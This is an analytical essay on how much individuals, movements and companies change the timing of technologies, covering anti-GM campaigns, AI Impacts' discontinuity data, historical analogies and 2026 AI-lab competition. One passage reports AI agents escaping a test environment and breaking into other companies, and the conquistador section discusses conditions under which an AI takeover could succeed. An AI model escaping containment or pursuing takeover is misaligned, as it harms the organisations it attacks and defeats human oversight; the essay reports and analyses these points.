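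The campaign against genetically modified food had important advantages. Green parties were part of several national governments, and each country could set its own rules, so activists didn't have to win everywhere at once. Shoppers also gave up little by rejecting modified food, since it was at best slightly cheaper. Genetic engineering for medicines, which offered patients obvious benefits, met much less resistance.

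The moratorium may not have been entirely due to the campaign, since mad cow disease might have led to stricter rules anyway. Suppose a moratorium had a 25% chance without the campaign and a 60% chance with it. The campaign then raised the chance by 35 percentage points. Subtracting the 25% from 100%, because the moratorium did happen, would give 75 points and count good luck as part of the campaign's effect. These numbers are illustrative, but the same correction applies to any movement that got what it wanted.

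The main objection is that the campaign delayed modified crops in one region but didn't stop the technology. By 2018, farmers in the United States grew more than 70 million hectares of modified crops, while farmers in Europe grew only about 0.1 million. Europe also continued to import them. If European farmers would otherwise have planted 10 million hectares, the campaign and everything that accompanied it reduced the two regions' total by about one eighth.

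This objection is correct about the technology as a whole, so the campaign is not an example of a movement preventing an invention. But its effect within Europe was almost complete and lasted two decades, far longer than most inventors' lead over their nearest rivals. The campaign strongly affected where farmers used the technology and who controlled its use, but had little effect on whether it existed. A regional ban would matter much less for a technology whose effects cross borders whoever builds it.

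### The 2026 calls to slow AI

The effort to slow the most advanced AI systems in 2026 came largely from inside the industry. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. A copy of the public list (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

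According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, signatories made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or about 4% of their combined staff. That exceeds 3.5%, but signing a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed is far easier than facing a hostile government. A closer parallel is the defection of soldiers and police, which accompanied 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns in Stephan and Chenoweth's data. AI companies depend on their researchers much as governments depend on their security forces, but the letter did not ask anyone to stop work.

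The heads of the companies went further in the autumn. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in what AI models can do, but stressed that this did not mean halting their training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that the pace should slow. Their agreement took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits again (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

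Much less changed than these statements might suggest:

| Date in 2026 | What people asked for | What companies did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Government support for tools to pace AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
| 12 September | Slower gains in capability, with common limits | Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like that of employees |
| 30 November | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and postponed its next model |

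The most concrete step is Anthropic's reported delay of the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). But if an equally advanced rival doesn't wait, the world's most capable model will arrive no later.

The 14-day wait is short by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a case in which six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 1 to 1.5 years. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting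 to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China.

It is also hard to say how much the letter contributed. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Governments had already acted too. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. In his September essay, Amodei gives the break-ins and the growing speed of AI research as his reasons. An accident and existing regulation can therefore explain much of what changed, as they can with nuclear power.

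The letter may still have made it easier for company leaders to speak, since each could see that rivals' employees shared the concern. It also gained at least one ally in Congress, Gottheimer (2026), who backed it in *STATEMENT* and called for mandatory rules. Allies in government were also important to the European campaign, which took more than a decade to get its moratorium. Under Stephan and Chenoweth's rules, the effort to slow AI would count as a failure today only because it is still under way.

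## What sudden jumps and famous cases in technology's history show

If individual inventors are as dispensable as Gilfillan thought, the history of technology should contain few large jumps. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in technical measures. It calls these jumps *discontinuities* and sizes each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the project's findings on 37 trends (38 by the project's final count), such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

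### Turning a jump into years

The method compares a new record with where the old trend would have led:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity as the number of years the progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the number it actually took. It gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200, which would normally take 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend therefore doesn't count as a jump.

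The project called a discontinuity large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress, and moderate if it equalled 10 to 100 years. It also called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the new value clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

That judgment matters because the number of years depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The power of explosives by weight, compared with TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If the earlier growth was exponential, with two doublings in a thousand years, the jump to nuclear weapons took roughly eleven more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts, with more detailed data, puts it at about 7,000. If the earlier growth was linear, the same jump equals about 3 million years. Nuclear weapons are a jump under either assumption. The steamship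 *Great Eastern* is harder to classify because it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve, which seems to fit the growth of naval ships at the time better.

### The ten large, robust jumps

Ten events passed both tests. The researchers left out some enormous jumps, such as the Eiffel Tower's height, which was 10,000 years ahead of the previous trend, because they did not judge them to be robust.

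| Event | Measure | Years of progress | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | The Egyptian state |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and his backers |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A company led by Cyrus Field |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Field again, with a new company |
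| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | The German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Rival crews competing for a prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | A public agency, using a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | The US government, with British and Canadian help |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load | about 500 | The Soviet state, with the US close behind |
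| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Research groups following up another team's discovery |

In seven of the ten cases, one state or company seems to have been well ahead of everyone else. The other three, the flight, the missile and the superconductor, had close rivals. This is weaker support for the individualist view than it appears, because the size of a jump only shows how a new method compares with the old one. Measuring counterfactual impact would require comparing the maker with the next person who would have tried.

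The transatlantic telegraph cables show the difference between the size of a jump and one person's effect on its timing. Field led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in his own money and kept raising more after the failures. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. If another company had instead laid the first lasting cable in 1876, the jump would have been almost as large, because the alternative would still have been a ship that took about a week. Field's impact on timing would then be ten years, not 1,335.

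Some jumps happen because a technology crosses a threshold after years of gradual improvement. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. It lacked the range, and by the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they were much faster. The record for the fastest Atlantic crossing therefore reflected sixteen years of improvements at once when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919. Several other crews were preparing to fly, so Alcock and Brown probably made little difference to the date. Intercontinental missiles are similar, because a ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump without knowing who would make it.

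The ten events are also less independent than they look. Field was behind two of them, the *Great Eastern* laid his second cable, and four of the ten concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Five were robust but moderate, and the other 48 occurred in trends too short, sparse or noisy for a clear verdict. Whitney's cotton gin, with a jump of 10 to 25 years, is among the 48. AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of its 38 trends, and a large, robust one in 12 (32%). Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend on average, but they accounted for 14% of all progress.

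Progress often stayed fast after a jump. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, whoever makes a jump may not lead for long, because the discovery opens up improvements that others can make.

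### How common jumps are, and whether they matter

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked specifically for cases with jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they started from about ninety suggestions, some found by searching online images for abrupt graphs. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound.

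A technology can also jump in one measure without mattering much to society. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, but Brunel seems almost irreplaceable only because hardly anyone else wanted such a ship. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air but was only accurate enough to hit a city. Conversely, penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and the printing press caused no robust discontinuity in the number or price of books.

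Jumps were most common in product features, such as ship size, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Grace asks whether jumps arise more easily in trends that people don't care about. That would make sense, since one rich enthusiast can get far ahead where nobody else is competing.

To get a less biased rate, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not looking for jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he judges that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 may have had one and 18 probably did not. He calls 12 of them big, which is 24% of the 50. If a closer study confirmed a third of those as large and robust, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%. The 12 include aviation but not the telephone, which changed society and made Bell famous but probably had no discontinuity.

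The 8% depends on Sempere's assumption that a third would survive closer study. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that the project had examined seven of the technologies Sempere considered big and found large, robust discontinuities in three. That fits his assumption, but with only seven cases the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 82%. Sempere also relied mostly on Wikipedia entries and his own judgment, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

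Excluding printing, the big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 for older technologies. That implies roughly a 1% chance of a jump each year for a technology that will jump at some point. If we know nothing else about a technology, the annual chance is about 8% of that, or a little under 0.1%. Over twenty years, the first rate gives an 18% chance of a jump and the second less than 2%, so a forecast depends heavily on whether there is reason to think the technology will jump at some point. For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, at perhaps 2% a year, but he admits he had no principled method for this.

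Sempere's main reason was that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, might have been a discontinuity. Other commenters replied that it had followed the existing trend, and one argued that a jump in spending differs from a jump in technology. The distinction helps in judging an actor's impact, because any rival with the same money could produce a jump in spending.

### Mokyr's three levels of contingency

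Neither count shows whether a technology had to exist at all. People who think inventions are inevitable usually cite multiples, cases where several people independently invented the same thing. Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, argues that multiples show only that an invention was highly probable given what people already knew. He describes three levels at which history could have gone differently.

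The first level is knowledge of nature. China had the compass by the Song period, and its scholars knew a great deal about magnetism, but they seem not to have understood electricity. Mokyr therefore doubts that China would have invented the electric telegraph without Western influence.

People may not apply knowledge they already have. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery because it seemed to destroy pain. Yet surgeons and dentists did not adopt anaesthesia until the 1840s.

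Societies don't always choose between available techniques on technical merit. By the end of the First World War, engineers had three workable ways of transmitting continuous radio waves. The vacuum tube became standard, but Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why radio could not have developed from one of the others.

He expresses the importance of the first level as a probability:

P(invention) = P(invention | knowledge) × P(knowledge) + P(invention | no knowledge) × P(no knowledge)

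Suppose people are 90% likely to make an invention if they have the relevant knowledge and 1% likely if they don't. If the knowledge has a 20% chance of emerging, the invention has a chance of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 19%. In a world where the knowledge did emerge, historians would find many independent inventors and might call the invention inevitable. Long chains of likely steps are also less certain than they look, since ten steps that each have a 95% chance all happen only about 60% of the time.

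Anaesthesia shows how near-simultaneous discoveries can mislead us about how early a discovery was possible. Crawford Long operated with ether in 1842, Horace Wells used nitrous oxide in 1844, William Morton made ether famous in 1846, and James Simpson introduced chloroform in 1847. They did not all work independently, but the cases of Long and Wells alone suggest that anaesthesia was likely to be discovered around then. Mokyr thinks it could have been discovered a century earlier. None of the four was indispensable by the 1840s, but a surgeon who had tried ether in 1750 might have spared several generations a great deal of pain.

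Mokyr holds that background knowledge is indispensable but that any particular individual may not be. If history ran again with the same knowledge, he thinks, technology would differ in detail but not in essence, so his argument doesn't support Carlyle's great-man view of history. His comparison with China is also only one case, which contact with Europe cut short. When we forecast a living actor's impact, much of the relevant knowledge already exists, so the actor's best chance to make a difference is to apply that knowledge or influence which version of a technology society adopts.

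### The atomic bomb

People often compare advanced AI with the atomic bomb because one far-sighted person and then one state seem to have reached a decisive technology first. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one, cost about $23 billion in 2018 money and tested its first bomb in July 1945.

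Szilard was probably easier to replace than this story suggests. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might follow. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. British research based on that result probably did more than Einstein's letter to persuade the American government to commit fully to building a bomb.

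The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. That gap may understate how much the Manhattan Project sped up the bomb's development, because Soviet spies had obtained the American design, the first Soviet bomb closely copied it, and everyone knew by then that a bomb could work. Without the American project, the Soviet one might have taken much longer or received less money.

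The main difference between nuclear weapons and AI is physical. A nuclear explosion requires a critical mass of material, so the first working bomb was already thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight. The few AI trends that AI Impacts examined were much smoother. For example, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018.

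The analogy would apply to AI only if AI had a similar threshold, beyond which a small lead in development becomes a huge lead in power. The leader would also have to prevent others from copying the technology, or secure lasting control before they did, and the United States did neither.

### The Wright brothers

People who think a small team can beat a rich institution often cite the Wright brothers. They made bicycles in Ohio and paid for their own experiments. Their main American rival was Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 from the War Department. In December 1903, Langley's aircraft crashed into the Potomac River for the second time, nine days before the Wrights flew.

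The Wright brothers' lead was real but fairly short. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in public in Paris in 1906, in an aircraft with a quite different design. If he would have done so without them, the Wrights brought powered flight forward by about three years. They may have advanced controlled flight by more, since their method of steering was still well ahead of European designs when they demonstrated it in France in 1908. Their longest flight on their first day of powered flight lasted under a minute, and other people did much of the work that later made aircraft important.

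The Wrights' case differs from technologies that require huge investments mainly because their problem was unusually cheap to work on. They tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and learned to steer by flying gliders before they built an engine. Langley had more money and a more powerful engine but had focused less on control. The analogy therefore applies when progress depends on a neglected problem that a few people can study with cheap, quick experiments, but not when it depends mainly on who can afford the most computing power.

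### The conquistadors

The Spanish conquests in America are evidence about taking control rather than inventing technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small group can sometimes conquer a far larger society without an overwhelming technological advantage. Hernán Cortés did so in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo attributes their success to better weapons combined with more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He infers that an AI system might also be able to take over without godlike abilities.

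Critics replied that smallpox and other diseases explained much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo then began a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests and, before finishing it, published his expectations in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He was 80% confident that, after reading it, he would give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. He later judged this prediction correct because Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. He was also 90% confident that Pizarro had learned from Cortés, and found that Pizarro had even interviewed him. He rated his prediction that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomacy as unclear. Writing the predictions down was a good precaution against hindsight bias, but they were vague, and Kokotajlo scored them himself from one old book.

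The "small group" of conquerors also had a great deal of local help. At the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, some 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards fought beside 50,000 to 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up at most 3% of their side. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions argued that Cortés and Pizarro overthrew new and very unpopular empires, and that the Spanish had much less success against the more fragmented Maya.

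Governments and rivals today can watch a company or an AI system and learn from what it does elsewhere, whereas the Incas had heard nothing of what happened to the Aztecs. The analogy would hold only if power were so concentrated that capturing a few people or systems gave control of the rest, many insiders were willing to help, and the defenders understood the danger too late.

### Three questions to ask of any analogy

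The first question about a famous case is whether anyone chose it before knowing how it ended. History would have examples of small groups that won whether such groups win 1% of the time or 50%, so we learn little from finding one about how often they win. Kokotajlo guessed that there would be a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro before he came across Afonso. That is better than picking all three from memory, but he was still looking for a success. It would be fairer to select cases by how they began, for example by taking every Spanish expedition that set out to conquer part of the American mainland.

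A rule like that also identifies the matching failures. Juan Ponce de León went to Florida in 1521 and died after a battle there. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's settlement on the coast of Georgia collapsed in 1526. Pánfilo de Narváez set out for Florida in 1527 with about 600 people, and only four of them reached Mexico City. Hernando de Soto had grown rich in Peru and, according to History News Network, spent his fortune on a large army for Florida, where he and many of his men died. Counting Cortés and Pizarro, two of the six succeeded. The list is incomplete, so this is not a base rate. But de Soto failed despite having money, horses, steel and experience, which suggests that those advantages weren't enough where there was no central empire to seize.

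The other two analogies also include failed attempts. Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, who worked on flight before the Wrights, both died in glider crashes in the 1890s. Germany began wartime fission research in 1939 with some of the world's best physicists but never built a working reactor.

Finally, a forecaster should identify the mechanism behind each historical case and check whether it applies to the present one. The bomb depended on a threshold, so the forecaster should look for sudden changes in what AI systems can do as developers add computing power. The conquests depended on capturing a central authority with help from its discontented subjects. The Wrights' advantage was that they could run cheap experiments on a neglected problem. A laboratory that must spend $10 billion before its first serious test does not share that advantage, even if its founders are as unknown as the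 Wrights were.

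## What today's AI companies and models show

The atomic bomb gave its first maker a sudden lead because it depended on a threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed since 2008 about whether AI has a threshold too. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He meant that one AI system would improve itself, within weeks or hours, until it was far smarter than anything else. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view as many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology building on earlier ones.

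One small team could decide the future of the technology if Yudkowsky is right, but if Hanson is right, even the leading company usually has several others close behind it.

### A fast race with many runners

The best public measure of who is ahead is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining models' scores on many tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the index is useful only for comparing models. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days.

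In mid-August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.5. OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta all had models within 7.4 points of it. The gap between first and eighth place is about six months of progress, so ability is spread much more evenly among AI companies than market value is. This even spread favours Hanson, and so does the size of the teams. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 had almost 300 names.

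The speed of progress favours Yudkowsky's view. Less than four years passed between the release of GPT-4 and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with a transition that takes many decades. But this quick progress has happened at many companies, whereas Yudkowsky predicted a local jump.

People who lean towards Yudkowsky's view reply that the jump should come only once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. A close race before then is compatible with both views, but it is still evidence for whichever view made it more likely. Suppose Hanson's view implied a 90% chance that the leaders would be this close in 2026, and Yudkowsky's implied 60%. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give Hanson's a 60% chance.

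They also point out that OpenAI and DeepMind were once small teams that caught up with much larger ones. A small team with exclusive access to a far better AI programmer might do it again. The usual answer is that companies sell such tools to almost anyone who will pay, and that performance has depended more on computing power and engineering than on clever ideas.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who later took up the argument with Yudkowsky, holds that progress is smooth wherever many people work on a valuable problem, because they find the easy improvements quickly. But a defender of this view can explain away a sudden advance afterward by saying that few people were working on the problem. In 1903, for example, many people were working on flight but few on steerable gliders, so the Wright brothers' field could be called crowded or empty. The prediction means more if someone names the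 field in advance. It has held up well so far for general-purpose language models.

### How long leads last

GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost it and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

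These figures make the leading company look easier to replace than it was, because companies often overtake themselves. In Epoch's data, eight of the 17 changes were from one OpenAI model to another. A better measure of counterfactual impact is how long it took until a different company had a model that scored at least as high:

| Record | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Time taken |
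|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 days |
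| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | about three months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | about a week |

For the 12 records between September 2024 and April 2026, the median lead was about three and a half months, and the range was 16 to 216 days. The exact figures are unreliable because each score has a margin of error of a few points. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. Counting that as a match would shorten GPT-5.2 Pro's lead from 126 days to 56.

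OpenAI nevertheless held the record on 596 of the 635 days (94%) from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026. Google held it on the other 39. So a company can lead almost continuously even though a rival matches each of its models within months. If OpenAI had not existed and its rivals had worked at the same pace, the best available model at any given time would typically have been a few months behind the actual best, even though OpenAI led for most of those 21 months.

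A company can release a model that beats the previous record by a wide margin and still have little effect on when that level of capability becomes public. Claude Fable 5.2 is an example. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives its index score as 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that usually takes more than four months. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes them as the two models at the top of the index. OpenAI can't have built its model in a week, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly finished when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore brought that level of public capability forward by about a week.

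Release dates are an imperfect guide to what companies can do. A company may release a model early because a rival has just released one, or keep a stronger model to itself for months.

Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. (Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in, and Astra's later rose to 169.) Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

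### Open models and access to chips

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models limit how long a company can keep an ability to itself. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models.

Those two figures seem inconsistent, since a gain of 8 points usually takes about seven months. One reason is that the top score rises in steps. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April 2026. Closed models had passed that level five months earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from 150.3 to 153.1. But by April the record was about 7.5 points above Kimi's score.

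*How far behind are open models?* also distinguishes two ways to measure the lag. The backward-looking gap is the time since closed models were as good as today's best open one, and the forward-looking gap is the time until open models are as good as today's best closed one. The 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 can serve as the forward-looking gap for September 2024 or the backward-looking gap for January 2025. Forecasters usually want the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure yet for today's models.

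The index may understate the true lag, since Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on tests. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and every model to hold the top score in that time was American.

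Differences in access to chips could widen this gap. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to use them in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that since 19 November American rules have also required licences for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely.

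If the top score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will rise by 7 points between releases for a company that releases a major model every six months, and by 14 for one that releases a major model once a year. The US government might therefore do more to lengthen American companies' lead than any one of those companies could through its own research. This would affect control as well as timing, because it would also change who has the best models.

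### Two proofs and who made them possible

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he says "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

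The counterfactual impacts of Alpöge, Claude and Anthropic don't have to add up to 100%. If the proof needed both a mathematician's guidance and a very capable model, then removing either would have prevented it, at least for a while. A better way to compare them is to estimate how long it would have taken to replace each one.

If mathematicians had had a constant 2% chance of proving the hypothesis each year, they would have had only about a 3% chance of failing for 167 years. Their real chance was therefore probably lower, perhaps 1% a year, which implies an expected wait of another hundred years without AI. If mathematicians with the AI of late 2026 have a 50% chance each year, the expected wait without Alpöge is two years.

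Both percentages are guesses, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact values. Most of the reduction in the wait comes from the arrival of very capable AI, and only a small part from the person who happened to use it first. Alpöge may still have been harder to replace than this suggests. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with its record score in mathematics, about two months before, and nobody had used it to prove the hypothesis. Either Alpöge's guidance mattered, or Claude had abilities that the tests don't measure, or other people had not tried hard enough or had been unlucky. The tests don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because Latent Space reports that Astra had already scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

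Anthropic's contribution is harder to isolate because it both employed the mathematician and built the model. If a rival would have produced an equally capable model within a few months, as rivals usually have, Anthropic's model brought the proof forward by a few months at most. But Anthropic also had staff who could use its models in ways that outsiders could not, and the index can't measure how much this helped.

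The other proof separates the roles more clearly. In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, according to Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two people the conjecture is named after, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

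The startup chose the problem and built the system that directed the work, while Anthropic built the model and decided who could use it. Anthropic could presumably have attempted the same proof, as could any group with access to the model and a similar research system. The startup therefore looks fairly replaceable, but only by the few groups that could use the model. Once models that capable are public, many more groups could try.

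A three-day run is also short enough to repeat. Nobody can return to 1876 and remove Bell, but the startup could run its system ten times with and without each component. To keep the answer from leaking, the models would have to predate the proof and have no access to the internet. The results might look like this:

| Successful runs out of 10 | Ordinary software | Startup's research system |
|---|---|---|
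| Older public model | 0 | 1 |
| Non-public model | 4 | 6 |

In this invented example, the better model adds four or five successes and the startup's system adds one or two, so most of the improvement is due to the model. The same experiment would be harder for the Riemann hypothesis, because a mathematician who has seen the proof can't forget it.

Neither case gives a success rate, which would also require a count of the failed runs.

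### Why founder base rates don't fit AI systems

The share of seed-funded startups that become unicorns, 2.6%, is a poor base rate for forecasting whether a particular AI system will transform a technology. It would be poor even if it measured technological effect rather than private gain, because a founder, unlike an AI system, is one person with limited time whose abilities change slowly.

An operator can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a skill that would make one person locally useful can affect a whole industry within weeks. Copying also makes it unclear what counts as one actor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. It would make sense to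 treat them as one actor when judging their impact on mathematics, but the safeguards may matter so much for cyberattacks that they should count as two there.

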